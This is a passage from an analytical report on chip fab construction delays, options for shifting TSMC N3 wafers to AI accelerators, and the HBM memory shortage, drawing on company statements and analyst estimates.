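| TSMC Arizona, first fab | delayed by a year | in volume production since late 2024 |
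| TSMC Arizona, second fab | ahead of schedule, according to Wei | tools going in, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | – | first tools due in September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | – | in site preparation as of July 2026 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | – | groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, no production date |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | – | open since February 2024 |
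| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | – | production due in 2028 |
| TSMC Tainan, newest N3 fab | – | production due in the first half of 2028 |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | delayed to 2025, then to the end of 2026 | trial runs due this month, full production in 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor, second fab | – | construction reportedly under way, production due in 2030 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | from 2025 to 2026, then to 2030–31 | steel structure going up |
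| Intel Ohio, second fab | from 2026 to 2032 | completion due in 2031 |

#### Intel in Ohio

Intel's site in New Albany, Ohio, has the longest delay. The company broke ground on 9 September 2022 (Fortune, 2025) and planned to open the first fab in 2025. By early 2024 the target was the end of 2026. In February 2025, Intel told employees in its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* that it would finish building the first fab in 2030 and start operating it in 2030 or 2031. The second would follow in 2032.

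Intel gave a financial reason for the delay, saying it would continue at a slower pace and could speed up again if customer demand justified it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade* likewise attributes the delay to Intel's attempt to match investment to market conditions. Vugrincic (2026), in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, found that Intel was still adjusting its timetable to customer demand in August 2026.

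Work had been slow well before the announcement. Intel says its builders had poured more than 32,000 cubic yards of concrete by December 2023, 15 months after construction began. That is about 4% of the 785,000 cubic yards that Exyte's large fab needs. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) reported that workers had installed a major structural truss.

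A single slow project can distort an average. The first Ohio fab will take about 3,000 days on its current schedule. Adding it to the 22 American fabs of the 2010s would raise their average from 918 days to about 1,010, even though the other fabs took no longer to build. VerWey's data do not show how many of the 22 had a similar history.

Intel could not recover all of the lost time even if it found customers immediately. Even if the shell were already complete, the cleanroom, tools and qualification would take another 21 to 27 months by Supplyics' durations, so production could start in late 2028 at the earliest.

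Intel also left the finished shell of Fab 62 in Arizona without production tools for some time. It began installing them only in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

#### Samsung in Texas

Samsung also delayed its first fab in Taylor, Texas, while it waited for money and probably for customers. In February 2024 TrendForce reported that Samsung had postponed the fab to 2025 because it had not received CHIPS Act subsidies. The fab missed that date too. In July 2025 Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and the Taylor fab will produce them. *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로* (권, 2026) reports that the cleanroom was running and tools were arriving by late November 2026.

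Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in mid-to-late December (Wang, 2026). The OECD's definition would then count it as in production, although Samsung plans full-scale output only in 2027. Company targets usually refer to volume production, so they tend to be later than the dates in a database that counts from first silicon.

Weak demand cannot be the only reason American fabs take so long. Samsung said in July 2026 that it could not add advanced capacity fast enough for its customers, and a construction news account on LinkedIn has since reported that work has begun on the company's second fab in Taylor. The fab will have about 50% more floor space than the first. Samsung aims for mass production in 2030, three to four years after the start of construction, even though it already has a fab on the site.

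#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and had been building there for five years by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the first fab has made N4 chips, a version of N5, in high volume since late 2024. That fab therefore took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production. This is a year longer than VerWey's American average for the 2010s, though some of the difference is because VerWey's measure ends at an earlier point.

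The second fab, for N3, is doing better. TSMC completed the structure in 2025 and was installing equipment by mid-October 2026. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports Wei saying that the fab is ahead of schedule and will start production in the third quarter of 2027. He presumably meant the current schedule, which may not be the original one. Production would start only 9 to 12 months after the first tools arrived, compared with the 12 to 15 months that Supplyics allows. TSMC already runs N3 in Taiwan and now has a trained workforce in Arizona, so the shorter gap is some evidence that experience helps. Customers must still qualify their own designs on the new line before they can rely on it.

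The third fab should receive its first tools in September 2027. If it took as long as the second fab to go from first tools to production, it would start production in mid-to-late 2028, well before TSMC's public target of the end of the decade. Installing the tools and qualifying the processes may take longer, however, because the third fab will use newer processes, N2 and A16.

TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no date for production. First production would come in June 2029 if the fab takes VerWey's average time for American fabs, and volume production would begin in mid-2030 if it takes as long as the first Arizona fab.

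#### TSMC in Japan and Taiwan

TSMC opened its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in February 2024, while the first Arizona fab was running a year late. The Kumamoto fab makes older types of chip, so the comparison favours Japan somewhat. The second Kumamoto fab will make N3 chips, and TSMC expects mass production in 2028.

The shortest schedule is for a new N3 fab in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC announced it on 15 October 2026 and plans to start production in the first half of 2028, 14 to 21 months later. Wei said strong customer demand had prompted the decision, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. VerWey's average for Taiwan in the 2010s was 21 months from the start of construction, excluding permits and design.

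TSMC probably began work before the announcement or is using a building that it had already started. Exyte's 13 months of construction and the nine to twelve months for tools in Arizona add up to 22 to 25 months. At that pace, TSMC would have had to begin construction by August 2026 to start production even at the end of June 2028. TSMC also has the advantage of having already completed 20 fabs and packaging and testing plants in Tainan.

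The 14 to 21 months reflect how soon output can rise when a company already has a site, experienced crews and a working process, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a firm could build a fab on new land. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the new fab's capacity, so its contribution to the supply of N3 wafers is still unknown.

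## Raising AI chip output before new fabs open

TSMC's next N3 fab, the earlier of the two it plans for Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. Until then, extra N3 wafers must come from existing fabs. TSMC can give AI firms wafers that would otherwise become phone and PC chips, convert N5 lines to N3, send some process steps to other fabs, and get more wafers and more working chips out of each line.

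### N3 capacity in 2026

TSMC does not publish its capacity at each node, so figures come from analysts and from reports about what it tells suppliers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that N3 capacity was 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI estimates 400,000 wafers a quarter for late 2025, or about 133,000 a month, and the news site TechNode gives 160,000–175,000 a month for the second quarter of 2026.

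If these reports are right, N3 capacity grew by more than 40% in a year when TSMC had no new N3 fab due to open. TSMC has not said how much of the growth came from converted N5 lines, new tools in existing buildings or faster work. TSMC probably can't repeat the increase many times. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2026 that the company was short of cleanroom space and would not be able to fully meet demand for two years.

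Demand has grown as well. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, an analyst suggested that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, customers were still raising their forecasts by October, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

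### AI's share of leading-edge wafers in 2025

How much capacity TSMC could move to AI depends on how much AI already uses. Epoch AI estimated how much the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use.

The calculation starts with chip sales. Companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides their revenue by estimated prices. It then adds the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, which have already used wafers but haven't been sold. It uses die sizes and yields to convert the total into logic and packaging wafers, and the memory in each chip to calculate the demand for HBM.

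Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component separately:

- For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. It then scales the result up, because TSMC makes only about 90% of the world's advanced wafers.
- For HBM, it uses Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
- For CoWoS, it uses analysts' figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and assumes steady growth in between.

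Epoch AI compares the chips shipped in 2025 with the wafers that fabs made from about September 2024 to August 2025, because chips ship 16 weeks after their logic is produced.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and a most likely value. It then draws a random value from each range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results give the margin of error. This margin covers only the uncertainty in the chosen ranges, so it does not account for the error if a true price falls outside its range.

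The four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the 3–5 nm logic wafers, which come from the N3 and N5 families and their competitors. That was roughly 400,000 wafers out of a total supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The true figure for AI is somewhat higher because Epoch AI's estimate leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, as well as the CPUs and networking chips that accelerators need. The documentation for Epoch AI's component explorer also lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei among the designers it does not track. Even if the true share were 20%, the other 80% of the wafers would have gone to other products.

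An increase from 12% to 100% would multiply AI's supply of logic wafers by about eight:

100 ÷ 12 = 8.3

AI firms could not have used most of these wafers in 2025. If they already took 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, the remaining 10% would have allowed only about 11% more accelerators of the same design. Epoch AI therefore describes logic as a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025. AI firms could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, but they could not get much more memory or packaging until suppliers added capacity.

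### AI's share of N3

The reserve is much smaller on N3. Most 2025 accelerators used N5, while Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel bought much of the N3 output for phones and PCs. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3, which Google and AMD had already begun to use. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

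AI's share did not jump from 12% to 60% in a year, because the two estimates measure different things:

| | Epoch AI, 2025 | Chiam and colleagues, 2026 | Chiam and colleagues, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers counted | all 3–5 nm logic | TSMC's N3 only | TSMC's N3 only |
| AI chips counted | accelerators from four designers | accelerators, their CPUs and networking chips | accelerators, their CPUs and networking chips |
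| AI's share | about 12% | just under 60% | 86% |
| AI wafers if AI took everything | 8.3 times as many | 1.7 times as many | 1.2 times as many |

At constant N3 capacity, the rise from 60% to 86% would give AI only 1.4 times as many wafers:

86 ÷ 60 = 1.43

Capacity will also grow, partly through the new Tainan fab. If capacity rises steadily between the dates 정 gives and then stays at 210,000 wafers a month, TSMC can make about 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027. AI would get about 1.1 million of them in 2026 and 2.1 million in 2027, or 1.9 times as many. After 2027, AI could take few additional wafers from other N3 customers.

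AI chips may take around 40% of N3 and N5 wafers combined in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.8 million N5 wafers a year, plus 1.8 million on N3. If AI chips use about 400,000 N5 wafers in 2026, as many as they used on both nodes in 2025, their total is 1.5 million of 3.6 million wafers. Giving AI all the rest would multiply its supply by 2.4. This estimate mixes several sources and counts CPUs and networking chips only on N3, so it could easily be off by a quarter. Still, much of the eightfold reserve of 2025 seems to be gone.

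### Wafers from phones and PCs

A blank wafer can become phone chips or AI chips, depending mainly on which masks the fab uses. If an AI firm already has a chip designed for the same version of N3 that a phone maker uses, TSMC can start wafers for the AI firm instead of the phone maker without installing new tools. The extra accelerators would ship about four months later.

Chiam and colleagues expected phones to be the main source of such wafers. Phone makers had placed orders on the assumption that sales would grow slightly in 2026. Memory prices then rose, which makes phones more expensive, and the analysts saw signs that sales would instead fall by a little over 10%. Their calculation for the 437,000 N3 phone wafers of 2026 covers a small shift as well as a large one, and Google's TPU v7 as well as Rubin:

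| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubins | or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Nvidia would take almost ten months to ship 0.7 million Rubins at the pace it reported in December 2026. They would draw about two gigawatts, including their share of the power used by the rest of the rack. But the gain of 109,000 wafers is modest, at about 10% of the estimated 1.1 million N3 wafers that go to AI in 2026.

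Most of the wafers for 2026 have already entered production, so any further shift of wafers to AI chips will affect 2027 output. If AI takes 86% of N3 output that year, about 340,000 wafers remain for all other customers. A quarter of those wafers would be enough to make about 0.5 million Rubins.

TSMC's results so far show no collapse in its phone business. Its phone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose by 10% in the third, according to TSMC and the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. That left third-quarter phone revenue about 6% above the first quarter's. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by about 46% over the same period. Some phone chips have probably moved from N3 to N2, which would free N3 wafers without reducing phone revenue. Phone makers usually order more chips before the autumn launches, so seasonal orders may hide some weakness.

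### Converting N5 lines to N3

N3 production uses 85% to 90% of the same tools as N5, according to Tom's Hardware. To convert an N5 line to N3, TSMC has to add or replace the remaining tools, change the settings of the others and qualify the new process. Conversion avoids most of the cost of a new fab and reuses the existing cleanroom and its power, water and gas supplies. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan has four N5 sections and four N3 sections, so engineers and wafers do not have to travel far between them.

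Suppose TSMC converted a fifth of its N5 capacity, or about 360,000 wafers a year, to N3. An N3 wafer needs more EUV exposures than an N5 wafer, so the same machines would produce fewer of them. If the capacity for 100 N5 wafers could make 80 N3 wafers, TSMC would gain about 290,000 N3 wafers a year, enough for about five gigawatts of Rubin systems. That is about 24,000 wafers a month, as much as a medium-sized new fab would add.

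The benefit to AI depends on what the converted lines used to make. If they made phone or networking chips, AI gains wafers. But Blackwell also uses a version of N5, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Replacing Blackwell wafers with Rubin wafers reduces the number of accelerators, but total computing power can still rise because each Rubin performs 3.5 times as many FP4 operations as a Blackwell. Both packages contain two large logic dies, so at equal yields, 80 Rubin wafers would provide 2.8 times the FP4 computing power of 100 Blackwell wafers. With 16-bit numbers, they would provide only about 1.3 times as much.

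TSMC has not said how long a conversion takes. It should take less time than equipping an empty building, which took 9 to 12 months at the second Arizona fab. However, the line loses output while crews change the tools. If a line with 25,000 wafer starts a month stopped completely for three months, TSMC would lose 75,000 N5 wafers. Converting the line in stages would reduce the loss but take longer.

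The conversion seems gradual. In April, July and October 2026, TSMC said it was continuing. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter to 28% in the third, but TSMC's total revenue grew by 30%, so its N5 revenue hardly changed. Unless higher prices offset a fall in volume, TSMC has probably converted only a small part of its N5 capacity.

### More wafers and chips from each line

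A fab can also send some of its work elsewhere. TSMC says it shares capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 nodes, and Chiam and colleagues report that the company has moved some N3 process layers to other fabs. N7 and N5 fabs have the deep ultraviolet machines that print most N3 layers, so they could take over some of the less demanding layers.

Moving some of the N3 line's work to another fab raises output only if it relieves the tools that limit the line. If another fab took over 10% of the work of the busiest type of tool, the line could start up to 11% more wafers (1 ÷ 0.9), unless a different tool became the limit first. If EUV machines were the limit, moving layers that do not use them would not raise output. The wafers also have to travel between fabs, which takes time and adds some risk of contamination.

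Better scheduling can increase wafer output without moving any work. A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware. Some tools process batches of 25 wafers while others handle them one at a time, so wafers often wait. TSMC uses scheduling software to shorten the queues. It also analyses tool logs to find idle time and monitors process chambers so that technicians clean them only when necessary. TSMC hasn't published how many extra wafers these measures produce. If the busiest tools ran 92% of the time instead of 88%, the line could make about 4.5% more wafers.

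Such measures help explain how Chiam and colleagues could expect N3 use to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. That percentage is of nominal capacity, which depends on assumptions about downtime and about which steps the fab does itself. A line can exceed nominal capacity if it has less downtime than assumed or if more steps are done elsewhere, but probably not by much.

Higher yields help as well. An increase from 60% to 65% would give 8% more good logic dies from the same wafers. Combined with 5% from better scheduling and 5% from moving layers, the total gain would be about 19%:

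1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.19

These percentages are only examples. N3 has been in production for several years, so engineers have probably fixed many of the common defects, but large AI dies still have more room for improvement than small phone chips.

### Capacity at other nodes

Among the nodes that AI firms already use, N5 has the largest remaining reserve of capacity. The firms can order more N5 accelerators such as Blackwell without a new design, but those chips do less work per wafer and per watt than Rubin. TSMC also needs to convert the same lines to N3, and it cannot use a line for both.

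정 reports that N2 capacity will rise from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 110,000 by mid-2027, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a similar figure. TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Annual capacity can grow that much while monthly capacity rises only 22% between the end of 2026 and mid-2027 because the node was still starting up in early 2026. Phone makers free N3 capacity when they move to N2. However, AMD's MI400 accelerator uses N2 for its main computing dies, so AI firms will also compete for N2 wafers.

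N7 brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. AI chips made on N7 would use far more power for the same work, and current accelerators would need a redesign. In the short term, N7 production lines are therefore more useful for processing some of the layers in N3 chips.

TSMC makes roughly 90% of advanced wafers, and Samsung, Intel and others make the rest. TSMC's Wei, who has an interest in making a switch sound hard, said in July that a customer needs about five years to learn another foundry's technology, design and test a chip, and bring it up to volume. A designer that plans for two foundries from the start can use both. Tesla, for example, has arranged for both Samsung and TSMC to make its AI5 and AI6 chips. But an accelerator designed only for TSMC can't be moved to another firm's spare capacity within months.

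### What limits the shift

TSMC cannot simply take wafers from customers who have ordered them. Those customers plan their products around the deliveries, and many will need TSMC again if AI demand falls. Wei calls customer trust one of the three fundamentals of the business and said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues disagree, arguing that TSMC clearly prioritizes AI firms, whose large, complicated chips bring in more money and whose orders drive most of its growth.

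Both accounts may be partly right. TSMC can honour existing orders and still give AI firms most of the new capacity, along with any wafers that phone makers give up. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that Apple and Nvidia still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more N3 wafers. If those wafers came from another AI firm's allocation, total AI chip output did not rise.

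Higher prices shift some wafers to AI firms, but TSMC does not auction its capacity. TechNode reports that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because customers could not survive it. At moderate prices, phone makers can still afford wafers that AI firms would pay more for.

AI data centres also need chips other than accelerators, and these take up wafers too. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, have increased the demand for server CPUs. Wei said that TSMC works with customers to balance the wafers for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Taking wafers from server CPUs could leave data centres with accelerators they cannot use fully. AI data centres also need power management chips, which are made on much older nodes. In July, TSMC was short of capacity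 for these chips, even though demand for many other products on those nodes was weak.

Packaging and memory can also limit the number of extra accelerators. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. The 0.7 million Rubins from a quarter of the phone wafers would require 5.6 million HBM stacks, almost ten times the number in the Rubins Nvidia shipped in December.

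## Memory supply

Extra logic wafers become accelerators only if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply enough memory for them. In October 2026 SK Hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could deliver, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Buyers who expect to get half of what they request have a reason to request more, so some of that demand may not be real. But Samsung has also sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and is still receiving requests for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

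### Why accelerators use HBM

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read a large part of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. If the memory delivers this data slowly, the processor sits idle.

The data enters the logic die along its edges. Patel explains that HBM usually occupies the left and right edges, while the top and bottom carry connections to other chips. A die has only so much edge, so designers need as much bandwidth as possible from each millimetre. One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 gigabits per second:

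2,048 × 10 ÷ 8 = 2,560 gigabytes per second

DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs, has room for only 64 to 128 data lines along the same stretch of edge, at up to about 8 gigabits per second each:

128 × 8 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second

HBM4 therefore moves at least 20 times as much data through the same edge, and 40 times as much if DDR5 gets only 64 lines. Rubin's eight stacks together hold about 290 gigabytes and deliver about 20 terabytes per second, so the chip can read its entire memory in 14 milliseconds. With DDR5 along the same edges, reading that much data would take 280 milliseconds.

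### What HBM costs in wafers

HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. The vertical connections take up space on every die, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving stacking, only 89% of stacks will work. Samsung expects HBM4E and the generation after it to limit output further, because their dies are larger and need more wiring steps.

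Each bit of HBM4 therefore uses wafer capacity that could have made almost four bits for phones and PCs. At that ratio, the HBM in one Rubin uses as much capacity as about 1,160 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Its share of the rack's CPU memory is about 770 gigabytes. Together, these come to about 1,900 gigabytes, enough for 160 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM would be freed in 2026 if sales of consumer devices fell. The last column below shows how much HBM4 the same wafers could provide, which is a quarter of the freed bits.

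| Fall in device shipments | DRAM freed, billion gigabits | Share of all DRAM demand | Share of HBM demand it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3% | 8% |
| 25% | 28 | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 55 | 14% | 40% |

Chiam and colleagues equate the memory freed by a 25% fall in shipments with nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, by number of bits. But the freed capacity would cover only about a fifth of that demand once converted to HBM4. They expected shipments to fall by 10% to 15% and thought memory makers had already planned for this, so a fall of that size would add little to HBM supply.

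Patel expected a much steeper decline in phones, from 1.1 billion a year to perhaps 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Even then, the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of phones, because most of the decline would be in cheap phones, which contain less memory. Memory makes up a larger part of a cheap phone's cost, and buyers of expensive phones would mostly keep buying.

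The same figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 but 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers. This helps explain a warning from SK Hynix that more fabs do not necessarily mean more supply, which 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports. Suppose the industry uses 25 of every 100 wafers for HBM and then adds 20 wafers, all for HBM4. HBM output rises by 80%, but the total number of bits rises by only 6%:

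(75 + 45 ÷ 4) ÷ (75 + 25 ÷ 4) = 1.06

### How the shortage arose

Memory makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new fabs for three to four years because prices were low. Demand then jumped as reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, spread from 2024. A model's KV cache grows with the length of the text it processes, so ten times as much text needs a cache roughly ten times as large.

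Patel says this demand took about a year to raise memory prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. He therefore expects no meaningful new fab space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the makers won't have room for many of the tools they could buy.

New hardware needs more memory. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and each Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. Cloud companies are also replacing old servers, and the new ones need DRAM.

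Memory prices have risen steeply. In March 2026 Patel put phone memory at about $12 per gigabyte, up from $3–4, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Micron's results suggest that prices kept rising. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Micron's DRAM revenue had grown by 67% in one quarter, to $31.3 billion. In the quarter that ended on 3 September, higher prices pushed its gross margin to 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

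High prices for ordinary DRAM can also limit the supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, which removed the makers' main reason to shift wafers to HBM. They predicted that AI firms would have to pay more for additional supply in 2027. The prediction seems to have come true. Micron said in September that its HBM prices for 2027 had risen sharply, which had narrowed the gap between its margins on HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*.

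### New memory fabs

The table gives the position of the main DRAM projects of SK Hynix and Micron.

| Fab | Latest status |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | full capacity due by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | opening planned for 2027 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | construction of the shell brought forward |
| Micron Idaho One | first wafers due around mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho Two | design began in 2025 |
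| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | bought from another chipmaker |

Memory makers rarely publish their capacity in wafers, so spending is often the best guide to a fab's size. M15X, an extension of an existing fab, cost more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion), according to TrendForce. SK Hynix had been building it for two years when the first tools arrived in October 2025, according to *SK Hynix* in The Asia Business Daily. Nam (2026) writes in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the fab will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, a little over three years after construction began. That is near the lower end of the three to five years Wei gives for a logic fab.

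Yongin will probably add supply more gradually than its 2027 opening date suggests. SK Hynix plans to finish the shells of its new fabs early, open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. This limits its losses if demand weakens, but customers may have to wait for the later stages.

Micron said in September 2025 that Idaho One would produce its first wafers in the second half of 2027. The date has since been moved up to around mid-2027, according to Rallies' *Micron Accelerates 1-Gamma DRAM Ramp and HBM4 Shipments, Acquires $1.8B Tongluo Site*. If the ramp takes one to two years, as Wei says it does in logic fabs, Idaho One will reach full output between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, so much of it will not add to memory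 output until 2028 or later.

Samsung will spend 76.8 trillion won (about $58 billion) on its chip division in 2026, but 권's account of the company's October results call gives no opening date for a new memory fab.

### When the makers expect the shortage to end

SK Hynix and Micron have pushed back their forecasts, while Samsung's has hardly changed:

| Company | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
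|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October 2025: HBM shortage through 2027 | October 2026: memory shortage through 2030 |
| Micron | December 2025: tight supply beyond 2026 | September 2026: no end in sight |
| Samsung | July 2026: shortage through 2028 | October 2026: supply still tight in 2028 |

Memory makers expect the shortage to be worse in the next year or two than in 2026. SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung called 2027 the likely "worst year" (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung made a similar forecast in July (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron expects supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, even with all the cleanroom space the industry plans to add.

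All three companies are negotiating contracts that last for years, so they benefit when customers expect a long shortage. However, customers have also committed their own money based on that expectation. Micron has signed 26 agreements worth about $150 billion, under which customers must pay even if they do not take the memory. These customers have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits, and some contracts run until 2031. SK Hynix has long-term contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. It says its output is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation.

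Some investors doubt that the shortage will last. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that a rally in memory shares stalled in July over fears of oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. A glut by 2028 would probably require AI spending to fall just as the new fabs ramp up. Binding purchase contracts make a glut less likely but do not rule it out, since they may leave nearly half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 uncovered.

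### Quicker ways to add supply

Buying an existing fab saves construction time. Patel says Micron bought one in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chip, and Rallies puts the price of the Tongluo site at $1.8 billion. But logic and DRAM fabs need different tools, and Patel warns that a firm cannot convert one into the other quickly. If Micron took over the site in the second quarter of 2026 and tools and qualification took the 12 to 15 months that Supplyics estimates, production could start in the second or third quarter of 2027. A greenfield fab begun at the same time, on the 39-month sample schedule, would start production about two years later.

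SK Hynix and Samsung are also trying to fit more capacity into their existing fabs, according to Patel. In December 2025 Micron said it was getting as much as possible from its current sites while it built new cleanrooms. One way to do this is to move to a newer process with smaller memory cells, which fits more bits on each wafer. SK Hynix is expanding its newest process, 1c, but says each move to a newer process now adds less output than before. Manufacturers also have to replace or add tools for each new process, so some lines lose production during the change.

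AI firms can make more accelerators from the same memory supply by putting less memory in each one. Some customers are considering a move from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. The DRAM dies for 100 accelerators would then be enough for 150. Each accelerator would have a third less memory if the dies held the same amount, although SK Hynix says that the larger capacity of HBM4E dies would make up for much of the loss. Bandwidth would not have to fall, because a shorter stack can have as many data lines. But the 50 extra accelerators would also need logic dies and packages, so this only works if those are available.

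### Accelerators with ordinary DRAM

Accelerators could in principle use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Patel's interviewer suggested this for AI agents, which can work for hours without anyone waiting for each reply. Ordinary DRAM would provide about four times as many bits per wafer as HBM4.

Patel objects that most of the processor's computing power would go to waste while it waited for data. Matching the bandwidth of one Rubin would take about 20 accelerators with DDR5. If they split the same 290 gigabytes between them, they would need a quarter as many DRAM wafers but 20 times as many logic dies, and the N3 wafers used to make those dies are scarce too. Serving more users at once would not solve the problem, because the accelerator can read the weights once for the whole group but has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

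AI firms can already lower costs on existing hardware by running models more slowly. Patel estimates that Anthropic could run its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed and cut the price by a factor of four to five. He argues that it doesn't offer this because hardly anyone wants a slower model, even for long tasks, where a job of several hours would take a day. That may change if memory stays scarce, but an accelerator with DDR5 would still have to compete with HBM hardware running in a slow mode.

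Ordinary DRAM is more useful alongside HBM than as a replacement for it. An AI system can move a KV cache out of HBM while an agent waits for another program to finish, then move it back when the agent resumes. Slower memory would also cause less delay in tasks that depend more on calculation than on memory, such as reading a long prompt. In both cases, the model still needs HBM when it writes its answer.

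### Three-dimensional DRAM

Another proposal is three-dimensional DRAM, which would have several layers of memory cells within a single die, as flash storage already does. HBM also has layers, but each is a separate die that takes up its own area on a wafer. Three-dimensional DRAM would produce more bits from the same wafer area and could produce many more per EUV exposure.

Memory makers plan an intermediate step before 3D DRAM. A present-day DRAM cell covers an area of 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. The next design, 4F², would cut that area by a third and fit up to 50% more cells in the same space. Patel expects 3D DRAM to follow by the end of the decade or early in the next. SK Hynix is developing both designs but intends to use the 6F² cell for as long as it can. Even on the makers' own timetable, 3D DRAM will arrive too late to relieve the shortage in 2027 and 2028.

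Patel thinks 3D DRAM will very likely succeed, but only after much more research and a major refit of the fabs. The lithography machines would change little. Makers would need many more deposition and etching tools, in a different mix from today's.

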